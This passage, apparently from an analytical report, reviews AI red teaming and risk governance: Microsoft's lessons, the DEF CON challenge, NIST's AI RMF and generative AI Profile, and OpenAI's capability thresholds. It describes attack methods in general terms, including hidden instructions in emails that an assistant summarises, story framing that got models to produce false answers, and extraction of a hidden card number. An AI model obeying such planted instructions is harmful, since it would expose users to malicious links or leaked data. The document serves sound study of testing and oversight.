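The sixth lesson is that responsible AI harms are pervasive but difficult to measure. An ordinary security flaw usually behaves the same way each time, and engineers can explain it and assess its severity fairly easily. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the team may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked, or what other prompts would do the same. People may also disagree about whether the answer was harmful.

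Many of these harms happen to people who weren't trying to cause them. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker gets it on purpose, and they complain that most safety research focuses on the attacker.

Their fourth case study concerns an ordinary user of an image generator. The testers wrote prompts that described people in common situations without specifying gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand. This was a sensible way to measure bias, but the paper includes only four images, described as representative, and no counts. A reader can't tell whether the boss was a man in 30 of the 50 images or in all of them. Even with the counts, somebody would have to decide what the right proportion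 was, such as an equal split or one that matched the actual workforce.

Fifty runs are enough to measure a strong bias fairly well. If the boss were a man in 45 of 50 images, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 78 to 97 percent, so the bias would be obvious despite the uncertainty. Fifty runs are much less useful for a rare harm. The reasoning behind Kaur's 299 clean prompts also gives a limit for any other number of runs. If a prompt produces a harmful output with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

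$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 50 clean runs this gives 5.8 percent. In other words, a prompt that causes harm about once in every 17 runs would still pass a test of this length one time in twenty. The bound falls roughly in proportion to the number of runs:

| Runs without a harmful output | 95 percent upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
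| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every harmful output. If it catches only 69 percent of them, as the automated grader did in the sample of mostly difficult replies, the bound after 50 clean runs rises from 5.8 to 8.4 percent.

Running the same prompts more times doesn't show how a model would answer other prompts. Suppose one in ten ways of phrasing a request always produces a harmful answer and the other nine never do. A tester who picks one phrasing at random and runs it 1,000 times has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, even though the table appears to rule out a rate above 0.3 percent. If the tester instead splits the 1,000 runs evenly among 20 randomly chosen phrasings, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 12 percent. So once a tester has run each prompt often enough to see how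 much its answers vary, it is usually better to add new prompts. But red teamers don't choose prompts at random, and nobody has a complete list of what users will type, so even the second test gives no strict upper limit on the rate of harmful answers in ordinary use.

### A company's account of its own work

The missing results in these three case studies limit what Microsoft's paper can support. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes much red teaming as a type of "existence proof", which shows that a failure can happen but doesn't estimate how often. By that standard, the scam case proves that someone could build the system, and the image case probably proves that the generator could produce stereotyped pictures. The case of the distressed user proves very little, because Microsoft's paper doesn't include the chatbots' answers.

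Bullwinkel and colleagues describe content harms as pervasive, but their paper has no figures that could establish how common they are. They say the team has seen these harms more often as companies build models into more applications. But the team also spent a growing share of its operations looking for them, so it would probably have found more even if the harms had not become more common.

The claim about automation has a similar weakness. Neither Microsoft paper compares a team that used PyRIT with one that worked by hand, or reports how many serious problems each approach found for the same effort, though software that can send a thousand prompts very plausibly tests more cases than a person typing them. The papers also seem to count operations differently. Lopez Munoz and colleagues write that the team used PyRIT in more than 100 operations, while Bullwinkel and colleagues count "over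 80" operations of all kinds, on more than 100 products, as of the same month.

Microsoft also chose which cases to publish, and all five include a weakness. None is a case in which the team found nothing, or in which a product passed its tests and then failed in use. Other organisations could learn more from such cases about how far to rely on a red team's clean result. The lessons may still help someone design a test, but a government could not use them to show that one testing method is better than another.

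### Open questions, and what came later

Bullwinkel and colleagues end with three sets of open questions. The first is how red teams should test for dangerous abilities such as persuasion, deception and self-replication, and what new risks video generators and more advanced models will bring. The second is how to adapt red teaming to other languages and cultures. The third is how to standardise it enough for organisations to explain their methods and findings to one another.

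Microsoft began to address the question about languages and cultures in July 2026, when *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). EXTRA consists of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and a network of outside specialists who can take part in red teaming where Microsoft's own staff lack the necessary expertise, including knowledge of particular languages and regions. Microsoft now says that outside expertise is essential in many cases, which goes further than the 2025 paper did.

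The gifts whose size is public are fairly small. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*), and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. The money is unrestricted, so the labs can choose their own research. This helps keep them independent, but they need not work on languages or test Microsoft's products. The network of specialists is therefore more likely to fill the gap directly. The announcement includes no test results, so it is too early to say whether the network has done so.

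*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives a more detailed answer to the question about standards. It describes the method of another company, Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies. Graders give one score to what the user asked for and another to what the model provided. They score the request before reading the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. The second score depends on how much the user would still have to do to cause harm. A user who gets working code only has to aim it, whereas an explanation of an attack still has to be turned into code.

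The two scores together determine a finding's severity. If a model provides a working vulnerability scanner, the finding is of medium severity when the user wanted to test their own software, but critical when the request identified someone to attack. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so an attacker can't avoid detection by asking for a tool in harmless-looking pieces. The method includes a distinction like Microsoft's between adversarial and ordinary users, although the similarity alone doesn't show that Scale took it from Microsoft.

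Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders, so a model that refused them all would be useless and not much safer. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that similarly measures whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. PyRIT's refusal-based scorer can't detect this kind of failure because it only checks whether the model refused.

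Scale calls its second score "capability uplift", but graders judge it from the content of the answer, without testing what the user could do by other means. Working code could therefore get a high score even if the same code were easy to find online.

Oathout and colleagues also report results for six models on 1,849 prompts. The worst, which anyone can download, produced a violation on 44 percent of them. Every leading closed model stayed below 16 percent, and the two best were below 1 percent. But the tests used single prompts rather than conversations, and a language model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The results therefore don't test the two-score method or show how often human graders using it would agree.

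## Research groups on whether red teaming can support a risk assessment

Scale's method is used to grade one finding at a time, but a government that wants to rely on red teaming also needs to know whether the whole exercise was done well. Before Microsoft published its lessons, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that outsiders usually couldn't tell. They warned that using red teaming to answer every regulatory concern "verges on security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

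### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues examined the public record of six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and the 2023 public event at DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaking.

The exercises were all called red teaming but had little else in common. Anthropic looked for risks to national security in one exercise, but broad aims such as finding any "harmful" behaviour were more common. Some developers picked experts to attack the model, some recruited a crowd, and some used language models. Two exercises ran for six or seven months before release, whereas crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Most testers could only send the model text and read its replies, though some experts also got a version without safeguards.

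These choices affected what the testers found. Some crowd testers were short of time and kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce, so harder kinds may have gone untested. Someone who read only the results could mistake the harm that was easiest to produce for the most serious one.

Developers published examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one of its own exercises. Nobody gave the full cost of an exercise. All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Releasing the model may have been the right decision each time, since the developers proposed repairs, but Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the repairs had worked.

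Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data. They think this balance is wrong. Their line between the two groups is debatable, though. They count phishing material as unacceptable in any context, but many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails as training.

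Feffer and colleagues see some value in red teaming, which in every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they object to treating the term as an assurance. The 2023 US executive order used it eight times without settling who should do the testing, with what resources, or what they should report, so a company could have satisfied the requirement with an afternoon of crowd testing. Even Google, in comments to NIST, complained that people use "red teaming" as a catch-all.

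The study relied on what companies had made public, so it can't show that their private testing was poor. But a regulator who sees only the public record can't judge that testing either.

### The question bank and the DEF CON event

As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after a test. They call it a starting point, not a finished guideline. The DEF CON event is a good case to try the questions on because its organisers published a lot about the event.

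According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, written by one of the organisers, developers lost interest in the event after ChatGPT's release brought them a wave of bad publicity, and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel it. A successful trial with students and support from the White House brought the developers back. The final agreement required the organisers to hide which model was which and to wait six months before disclosing flaws.

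In August 2023, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. They attacked models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The 21 tasks included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, invent a law or explain how to follow someone secretly. Participants chose their tasks and submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, which graders accepted or rejected.

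The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions. The success rate was therefore 42 percent of submissions (the slides give 45 percent, which doesn't match their totals) but only 15 percent of conversations. ITPro Today reports that graders accepted 76 percent of the submissions for faulty maths, 61 percent for invented geography and 45 percent for legal misinformation. The organisers' later report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), found that the most successful strategies, such as asking for a story, were hard to tell from ordinary prompting. People with no bad intentions could therefore get false or biased answers in the same way.

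Questions to answer before a test include what exactly the team is testing and how much risk is acceptable. At DEF CON, some developers supplied research models with little safety training, and others supplied whole services with extra layers of protection. The data didn't identify the developer behind each answer, so nobody could use them to rank the companies or to tell whether a safeguard had failed or had never been there. The organisers based the tasks on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but their results include no threshold for an unacceptable failure rate.

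For the test itself, the question bank includes whether the testers' resources realistically match an adversary's. The contest participants' resources didn't match a determined adversary's very well, because a scammer can spend weeks on an attack and connect the model to other software. The contest format also affected which harms got attention. Participants held 2,350 conversations about the credit card number and only 191 about whether a model treated minority groups inconsistently. The event therefore produced much more evidence about the first problem, but the number of conversations doesn't show which problem matters more.

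The bank also includes a question about whether someone else could reproduce the exercise, which depends partly on the grading. At a trial event at Howard University, the organiser who wrote the recap couldn't grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background, and he concluded that final grades needed more than one grader.

After the test, the remaining questions are who will fix the problems and who will make sure they do. Because the data omits the developers' names, readers can't connect a failure with the company that should fix it. Staff from Cohere and Google, whose models were among those tested, helped write the report, although it describes its analysis as independent.

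At the event, a large crowd found many kinds of failure in a weekend, but the results couldn't establish how often ordinary users encounter those failures or which model was safest. A risk assessor could use the results to identify harms but not to rate them.

The 2024 event at DEF CON had a narrower aim. Participants tested a single model and focused on the process of reporting its flaws, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). The model was OLMo, and *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how a panel from its safety programme judged the reports and paid for those that showed a need to correct the public documentation. This made it clearer what people were testing and who had to respond, but the event covered one model instead of many.

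### Starting before there is a model

Even a well-documented test of a finished model may come too late to change the most important decisions. Majumdar and colleagues therefore want red teams to examine the whole development process (the "macro level") as well as the model (the "micro level"). They divide the process into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

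Suppose a hospital wants software that summarises patient records. At inception, the red team would ask whether the job needs AI, who might lose out, and what the system must never do. During design, it would ask how a summary should show uncertainty and whether doctors will trust it too much. The team would then check whether the training data leaves out some groups of patients, and whether someone could tamper with the outside code the developers use.

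At deployment, the team would test what happens when an update fails, since doctors would still need the records. During maintenance, it would watch for a gradual loss of accuracy as patients and treatments change, and for staff who ignore warnings because too many are false. When the hospital retires the system, the team would ask who deletes the stored data and whether staff will wrongly assume that the replacement works the same way.

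At the micro level, the team looks for the limits of what the model can do and for unusual inputs that make it behave unexpectedly. The team should use what it learns at each level to guide its work at the other. If the model invents an allergy when two notes conflict, the team has to reconsider whether the hospital can rely on doctors to notice such errors. If nurses turn out to paste in notes written in another language, testers should try such notes on the model.

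Majumdar and colleagues also recommend measures that extend beyond one organisation, under the heading of meta-level red teaming. One is a shared centre for reporting flaws, because a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it. Another is to study groups of AI agents, since some failures may arise only when the agents interact.

They present no trial of the framework and concede that it would require organisational change, that methods from computer security may not all transfer to AI, and that much of the necessary software doesn't exist yet. The MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI* summarises related research that found red teaming can be more effective while a system is in development. This support is only partly independent, because one of the two groups behind the research is the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, to which Majumdar and Pendleton belong.

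The proposal also conflicts somewhat with the complaint from Carnegie Mellon. A red team that covers all seven stages carries out much of a risk assessment, but "we red-teamed it" becomes even vaguer unless the company says which stages it examined and how.

### Microsoft's reply

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the Carnegie Mellon paper as an example of "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming. In response to some of the concerns, they argue that red teams should imitate real attacks on complete products and choose tests according to the damage that could result. They don't claim that this makes a product safe. They think technical advances alone can't guarantee safety and that regulation also has a part to play.

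Microsoft's practice is a good answer to the objection about realism. A team that fills in Microsoft's threat model answers several of the questions that Feffer and colleagues want settled before a test. The practice also meets the objection that red teams ignore the system around the model. Majumdar and colleagues cite Microsoft's paper when they make that objection, so their outside proposal openly draws on the company's experience. But Microsoft's advice is mostly about attacking existing systems, and it doesn't give the red team a role in deciding whether to build them.

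The reply does much less to address disclosure. Feffer and colleagues want every report to include at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what fixes followed, and what other tests the system underwent. None of Microsoft's five case studies gives staff time or cost, and only the video service case study describes a fix.

The independence of red teams is also unresolved. Microsoft's red team is separate from the product teams but works for the same company. Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while an outside team that would recommend it often lacks the power to enforce it. Microsoft's paper describes no case in which the red team's findings stopped a launch.

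Microsoft separates the job of finding problems from the job of fixing them. Many of the practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) did both, and they gave vague answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. Combining the jobs may speed up repairs, but it gives people a reason to find fewer problems.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ask how to standardise red teaming and call their threat model a step in the right direction. Two reports in the same format would be easier to compare, but their results could still differ because of who did the testing or how.

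### Would another team find the same problems?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists factors that can change what a red team finds, including its members, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. Some of the Carnegie Mellon group have since tested the effect of instructions in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026). They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways, such as length and whether they defined harm.

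They then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 sets. For example, the instructions named just physical harm at the lowest level and a particular poison at the highest. An AI attacker used each set to write 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five models, for a total of 22,500 runs. The attacker, its method and the AI judge stayed the same throughout.

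Both the vaguest and the most specific instructions produced higher success rates than those in between, and short and long instructions did better than medium-length ones. Instructions that included examples were associated with more successes, and those that defined the harm with fewer. The same patterns appeared when a frontier model was both the attacker and the target. Definitions may still be worth including, but success rates from tests with and without them aren't comparable.

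The experiment used an AI attacker, and people might respond to instructions differently. It also measured how many attacks succeeded, so it doesn't show whether two teams would find the same problems.

Success rates can differ even when the attacks and the model are identical. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that some studies count one attempt per prompt, while others make many attempts and count the best result. If an attack works 5 percent of the time, the first method gives a rate of 5 percent. With 50 independent attempts, the second gives $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92 percent. Contests also differ in which attempts they count. In a 2025 contest, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3 percent. That rate can't be compared with DEF CON's 42 percent, which covers only the conversations that participants thought had succeeded.

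Judges add further disagreement. When Microsoft compared its scorer with human graders, the two disagreed on content about cyberattacks. A direct way to test agreement between teams would be to give the same product to two groups that don't communicate, then compare their lists of problems.

The nearest measurement comes from a different task, using AI models to find security flaws in ordinary software. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom* (2026) ran each of 24 configurations twice. The runs found 265 confirmed flaws in total, and the best configuration found 160 of them in its two runs. Thirty-eight flaws were each found by only one model, not necessarily the same one, so a search with fewer models would probably have missed some of them.

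The study measures the overlap between two runs as the number of flaws found in both divided by the number found in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$J$ ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, depending on the model. On average, one run finds a share $(1+J)/2$ of what the two runs find together, which is 68 percent at the low end and about 91 percent at the high end. These figures come from AI models searching code, so they can't be carried over to red teams, where people attack a chatbot. They do show how much one search can miss that a second search by the same searcher would find.

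An assessor with two red teams could use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many problems both had missed. Suppose each team finds 20 problems and 10 of them are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's problems, so if the teams work independently, it has probably found about half of all the problems. That suggests a total of about 40, of which the teams have found 30 between them. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy problems, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so more than 10 problems probably remain unfound.

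## The US risk management framework and its generative AI profile

A company that knows roughly how many problems its red teams have missed still has to decide whether to release the product. The US government's general guidance on organising such decisions is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It is voluntary, and any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI can follow it. A companion document on generative AI, published in July 2024, includes advice on red teaming.

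### Four functions and the records they leave

Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST wrote it after a public request for information, three workshops and comments on two drafts. The framework divides risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and divides those into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result an organisation should achieve, such as having documented how much risk it will tolerate.

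The Govern function applies to the whole organisation. Its leaders set policies, take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and assign roles. They also plan how to retire old systems safely. This work produces written policies, a list of responsibilities and an inventory of the organisation's AI systems.

The other three functions usually apply to one system at a time. In Map, the organisation describes what the system is for, who will use it and where, and which parts come from other companies. It then estimates the likelihood and size of each possible impact, good or bad. This record should contain enough information for a first decision on whether to build the system. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start at that decision too.

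In Measure, the organisation chooses its metrics, beginning with the most significant risks, and tests the system before release and regularly afterwards. People other than the system's front-line developers should take part. The organisation records the test sets, tools and results, along with any risks it can't or won't measure. Without a record of those unmeasured risks, a reader could mistake a missing result for a good one.

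In the Manage function, the organisation decides whether to go ahead with the system. It ranks the risks and chooses whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also produces plans for responding to incidents and monitoring the system in use, and a statement of the residual risk for buyers and users.

These are mostly the steps an assessor would follow for a workplace hazard such as a wet floor, with more attention to who is responsible. NIST warns that the actions are not a checklist. It expects most organisations to begin with Govern and then Map, but allows any order and wants them to repeat the functions as the system changes.

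### Twelve risks and 212 suggested actions

The subcategories of the 2023 framework don't mention red teaming. In October of that year, the executive order on AI instructed NIST to write a companion for generative AI. The result, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), has the subtitle *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. A profile applies the four functions to a particular technology or setting. This one starts from 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

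| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or correct guesses of personal information |
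| Environmental impacts | The energy and other resources that models consume |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Excessive trust, unwarranted distrust or emotional attachment |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and deliberate disinformation |
| Information security | Help with hacking, and attacks on the AI system itself |
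| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Outside data, models and software that nobody has properly checked |

NIST included only risks that already had empirical evidence, and left out speculative ones from more advanced systems. This was a reasonable rule in 2024, but it means the list goes out of date quickly. For example, the section on weapons cites studies in which language models, now several generations old, gave minimal help beyond an ordinary web search. None of the 12 headings specifically covers an agent that takes harmful actions nobody asked for.

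The rest of the Profile consists mainly of 212 suggested actions, 58 of them under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Each has a number, a short instruction and labels for the risks it addresses. Action MS-2.8-002, for instance, reads "Document the instructions given to data annotators or AI red-teamers." MS stands for Measure, 2.8 is the framework's subcategory on transparency and accountability, and 002 marks the second action in that group. NIST doesn't expect every organisation to carry out every action, since a company that only uses a model can't do everything the model's developer can.

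Some actions are much easier to check than others. An auditor could ask to see the red team's instructions, but would have a harder time checking MS-2.6-007, which calls for "regularly" evaluating whether people can get around the safety measures, because NIST doesn't specify how often.

The actions cover only 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. NIST explains that its public working group concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). More than 30 actions mention provenance, compared with 11 that mention red teaming. The subcategories without actions include those on documenting risk tolerance, deciding whether to proceed and documenting residual risk. The general framework still applies to them, and some actions elsewhere are relevant to the same decisions, but a company might most want detailed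 help with these steps.

### Advice on red teams

NIST treats red teaming as a form of "structured public feedback", alongside field tests and methods such as focus groups and surveys. Its definition is broader than the military practice of having a unit play the enemy, as the Army's opposing force does in the California desert. It covers any structured exercise that looks for flaws in an AI system, including inaccurate or discriminatory answers.

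The Profile describes four kinds of red team. The first is made up of members of the public, who draw on their own experience and tend to be more useful in large numbers. The second is made up of specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity. The third combines the two, and its specialists can check or improve the prompts that the public writes, which helps when specialists are scarce. The fourth pairs people with a generative AI system that also produces attacks. NIST notes that this can cost less, but that people and AI may be better at finding different harms.

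NIST says the quality of the results from any kind of red teaming depends on the testers' background and expertise. It recommends diverse teams that know both the subject and the culture in which people will use the system.

Action MS-1.3-003 is to verify that the people running such exercises are "not directly involved in system development tasks" for the same model. A company's own red team can meet this condition if it is separate from the developers, as Microsoft's is. The condition prevents people from evaluating their own work, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest that worried Feffer and colleagues. Another action recommends independent evaluations in proportion to the risk but doesn't require them to come from outside the company.

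NIST wants "additional analysis" of red-teaming results before they influence decisions, and warns that jailbreaking tests may not systematically assess how valid or reliable a system is. It suggests instead using field tests with large groups of users to estimate how likely a harm is in real use.

Action MS-4.2-005 is to document how the results affected the design, the release decision, monitoring and retirement. Feffer and colleagues often couldn't find this information in the public record of the exercises they studied. A company that followed the action would have this information, but the Profile doesn't require anyone to publish it.

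### An email assistant from start to finish

Suppose a company buys a language model and uses it to build an assistant that summarises employees' email, much like the example product Microsoft's red team describes. The figures in this example are invented.

Under Govern, the company decides who can approve the release and adds the assistant to its inventory, with the model version and any known problems. Action GV-1.3-002 is to set minimum thresholds for approval. The company will approve the assistant only if test emails with hidden instructions get a malicious link in front of the user less than once in 1,000 attempts. It also writes a plan for shutting the assistant down and has the supplier agree to report serious incidents.

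Under Map, the company notes that the assistant reads email from strangers and that busy employees will often act on a summary without opening the original. It sorts the possible failures under NIST's headings: hidden instructions under information security, an invented meeting under confabulation, and a colleague's salary in the wrong summary under data privacy. A short red-team exercise at this stage may find failures that nobody has listed, which is the purpose of MP-5.1-005. The company might also bar the assistant from sending email, which would rule out some of the worst outcomes with little effort.

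Under Measure, people who did not build the assistant attack it and keep a copy of their instructions. Of their 3,000 attack emails, 12 succeed, or 0.4 percent. These emails can't show how often ordinary summaries contain mistakes, so the company tests that in a separate trial with employees. It also records what it couldn't measure, such as what a patient attacker could achieve over several months.

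Under the Manage function, the company finds that the result is four times too high for its threshold. It adds a filter for hidden instructions and has the team attack again, and none of 3,000 emails succeeds. By the earlier calculation for clean runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is just under 0.1 percent, so the assistant barely passes, at least against attacks like the ones the team tried.

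The company then releases the assistant, tells employees what risk remains, and sets conditions for switching it off. If the supplier replaces the model, the company has to return to Map, because the 12 successes and the clean run might not apply to the new model.

### How much came from industry

The Profile and Microsoft's eight lessons overlap a good deal. Both cover instructions hidden in material that a model retrieves and include both old and new security problems. They also stress the testers' expertise and knowledge of local culture. The Profile includes an action on the wellbeing of people who see disturbing material during training and maintenance, similar to Microsoft's concern for its testers.

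But the Profile doesn't give enough detail to run a red-team operation. Action GV-3.2-005, for example, is "Engage in threat modeling to anticipate potential risks from GAI [generative AI] systems", but it doesn't list what a threat model should contain, whereas Microsoft does. The Profile also doesn't recommend trying simple attacks first or specify how many times to repeat a prompt. It is stronger than Microsoft's paper on measurement error, because MS-2.13-001 recommends estimating the bias and variance in metrics and human feedback, and the paper has no comparable instruction.

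The Profile predates Microsoft's paper, so NIST could only have drawn on the company's earlier practice. The Profile does cite industry sources, including OpenAI's report on the risks of GPT-4, NVIDIA's advice on prompt injection and a Google project on finding software flaws with language models. It cites nothing from Microsoft's red team, though one reference is a security blog's account of how an attacker could steal data through Microsoft's Bing Chat.

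The references also include the critique by Feffer and colleagues. On red teaming, the link to academic critics is therefore easier to document than any link to Microsoft.

NIST could also learn from companies less formally, through public comments on its April 2024 draft and a generative AI working group that was open to the public. The final Profile credits both, but it names only NIST staff and guest researchers and doesn't attribute any recommendation to a company. Microsoft's experience may have reached NIST this way, but the Profile itself shows only a resemblance to Microsoft's work.

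### After the executive order

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the Profile. The framework still had its basis in the 2020 law. The order had never made either document compulsory for companies in general, and NIST kept both available. By June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried a notice that version 1.0 was under revision, with no date for the new version. NIST had originally planned a formal review by 2028.

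NIST is also extending the framework to critical infrastructure. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the concept for a profile that would cover AI in ordinary computer networks and in the systems that control industrial equipment. The sectors include energy, water and transportation (ANSI, *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). A wrong output there could affect machinery, so this profile will need to address physical damage far more than the generative AI profile does.

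Two newer documents cover work that the Profile leaves vague. The first, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), is about automated benchmarks for language models and aims to make their results more valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, asked for comments on a draft until the end of March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on the reliability of AI agents, which can be hard to measure with a benchmark.

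AI 800-2 doesn't replace the Profile's advice on red teaming. Other official guidance also treats benchmarks and red teaming separately. NAAIMES (2026), a guide on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, refers readers to AI 800-2 for more on testing agents but excludes red teaming from its scope.

The second document, AI 800-4, covers monitoring after release. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review to collect gaps, barriers and open questions, and reports repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. The 2023 framework already included monitoring plans among its outcomes, but three years later the people who were supposed to carry them out were still asking how to do it.

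Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST is adopting the term "super intelligence", or SI, in its communications. Its programme page now refers to over 40 years of expertise in "SI-related research", so the term evidently includes ordinary AI. In November, NIST (2026) used the term for a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with a focus on agents. The Profile cites an earlier edition of the catalogue, and the draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026. The catalogue may be more useful to red teamers than the benchmark guidance because it gives them a common vocabulary for attacks.

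### No pass mark

In the email example, the company chose a threshold of one in 1,000. Suppose a competitor builds the same assistant and also finds 12 successes in 3,000 attacks, but has set its threshold at one in 100. The competitor can release the assistant without the filter and will have followed GV-1.3-002 just as faithfully, so both companies can truthfully tell customers that they use the NIST framework.

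The main objection to a voluntary list of actions is that following it can improve how a company reaches a decision but doesn't show whether the product is safe. One of the framework's outcomes is that residual risk should not exceed the organisation's tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself.

NIST deliberately does not set a risk tolerance. It argues that acceptable risk depends heavily on the setting, differs between organisations, and changes as systems and social norms change. A limit strict enough for summaries of patient records would be needlessly strict for summaries of a staff newsletter. NIST wants organisations to follow any limit that a law, regulator or profession has already set, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where none exists. It also warns that trying to eliminate all risk can waste resources.

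Another reason is that there was no consensus on how to measure AI risk reliably, which may be the strongest argument against a common pass mark. Attack success rates depend heavily on how a company runs and grades its tests, so a limit of one in 1,000 would mean different things at different companies. The better testing practices that AI 800-2 is meant to encourage would weaken this argument over time, at least for harms that benchmarks can measure.

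These reasons justify not having one threshold for every product, but they don't justify letting a company choose its threshold after seeing the results or keep it secret. NIST could have recommended that companies fix their thresholds before testing and publish them with the results, while still letting each company choose its own. GV-1.3-002 is similar but includes neither condition. If thresholds were published, a customer could at least see that one email assistant had passed a test ten times stricter than the other.

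A voluntary framework also depends on companies wanting to use it well, and a company under pressure to release a product has an incentive to set a high risk tolerance. NIST acknowledges that using the framework alone won't provide "the appropriate incentives". In 2023, it left it to future evaluations to determine whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

The framework contains one rule for stopping. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. NIST doesn't define "catastrophic" or "sufficiently" in numbers, and the organisation that wants to release the system judges whether the rule applies.

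## OpenAI and Anthropic: risk thresholds, risk reports and outside reviewers

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept. Two leading developers of frontier models have published policies on how they decide this for catastrophic risks, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both policies are voluntary, and neither covers everyday failures such as a biased image or a wrong summary.

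### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the danger meets five criteria, which The Decoder lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. Three kinds of ability currently qualify, and each has two capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or hold back.

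| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
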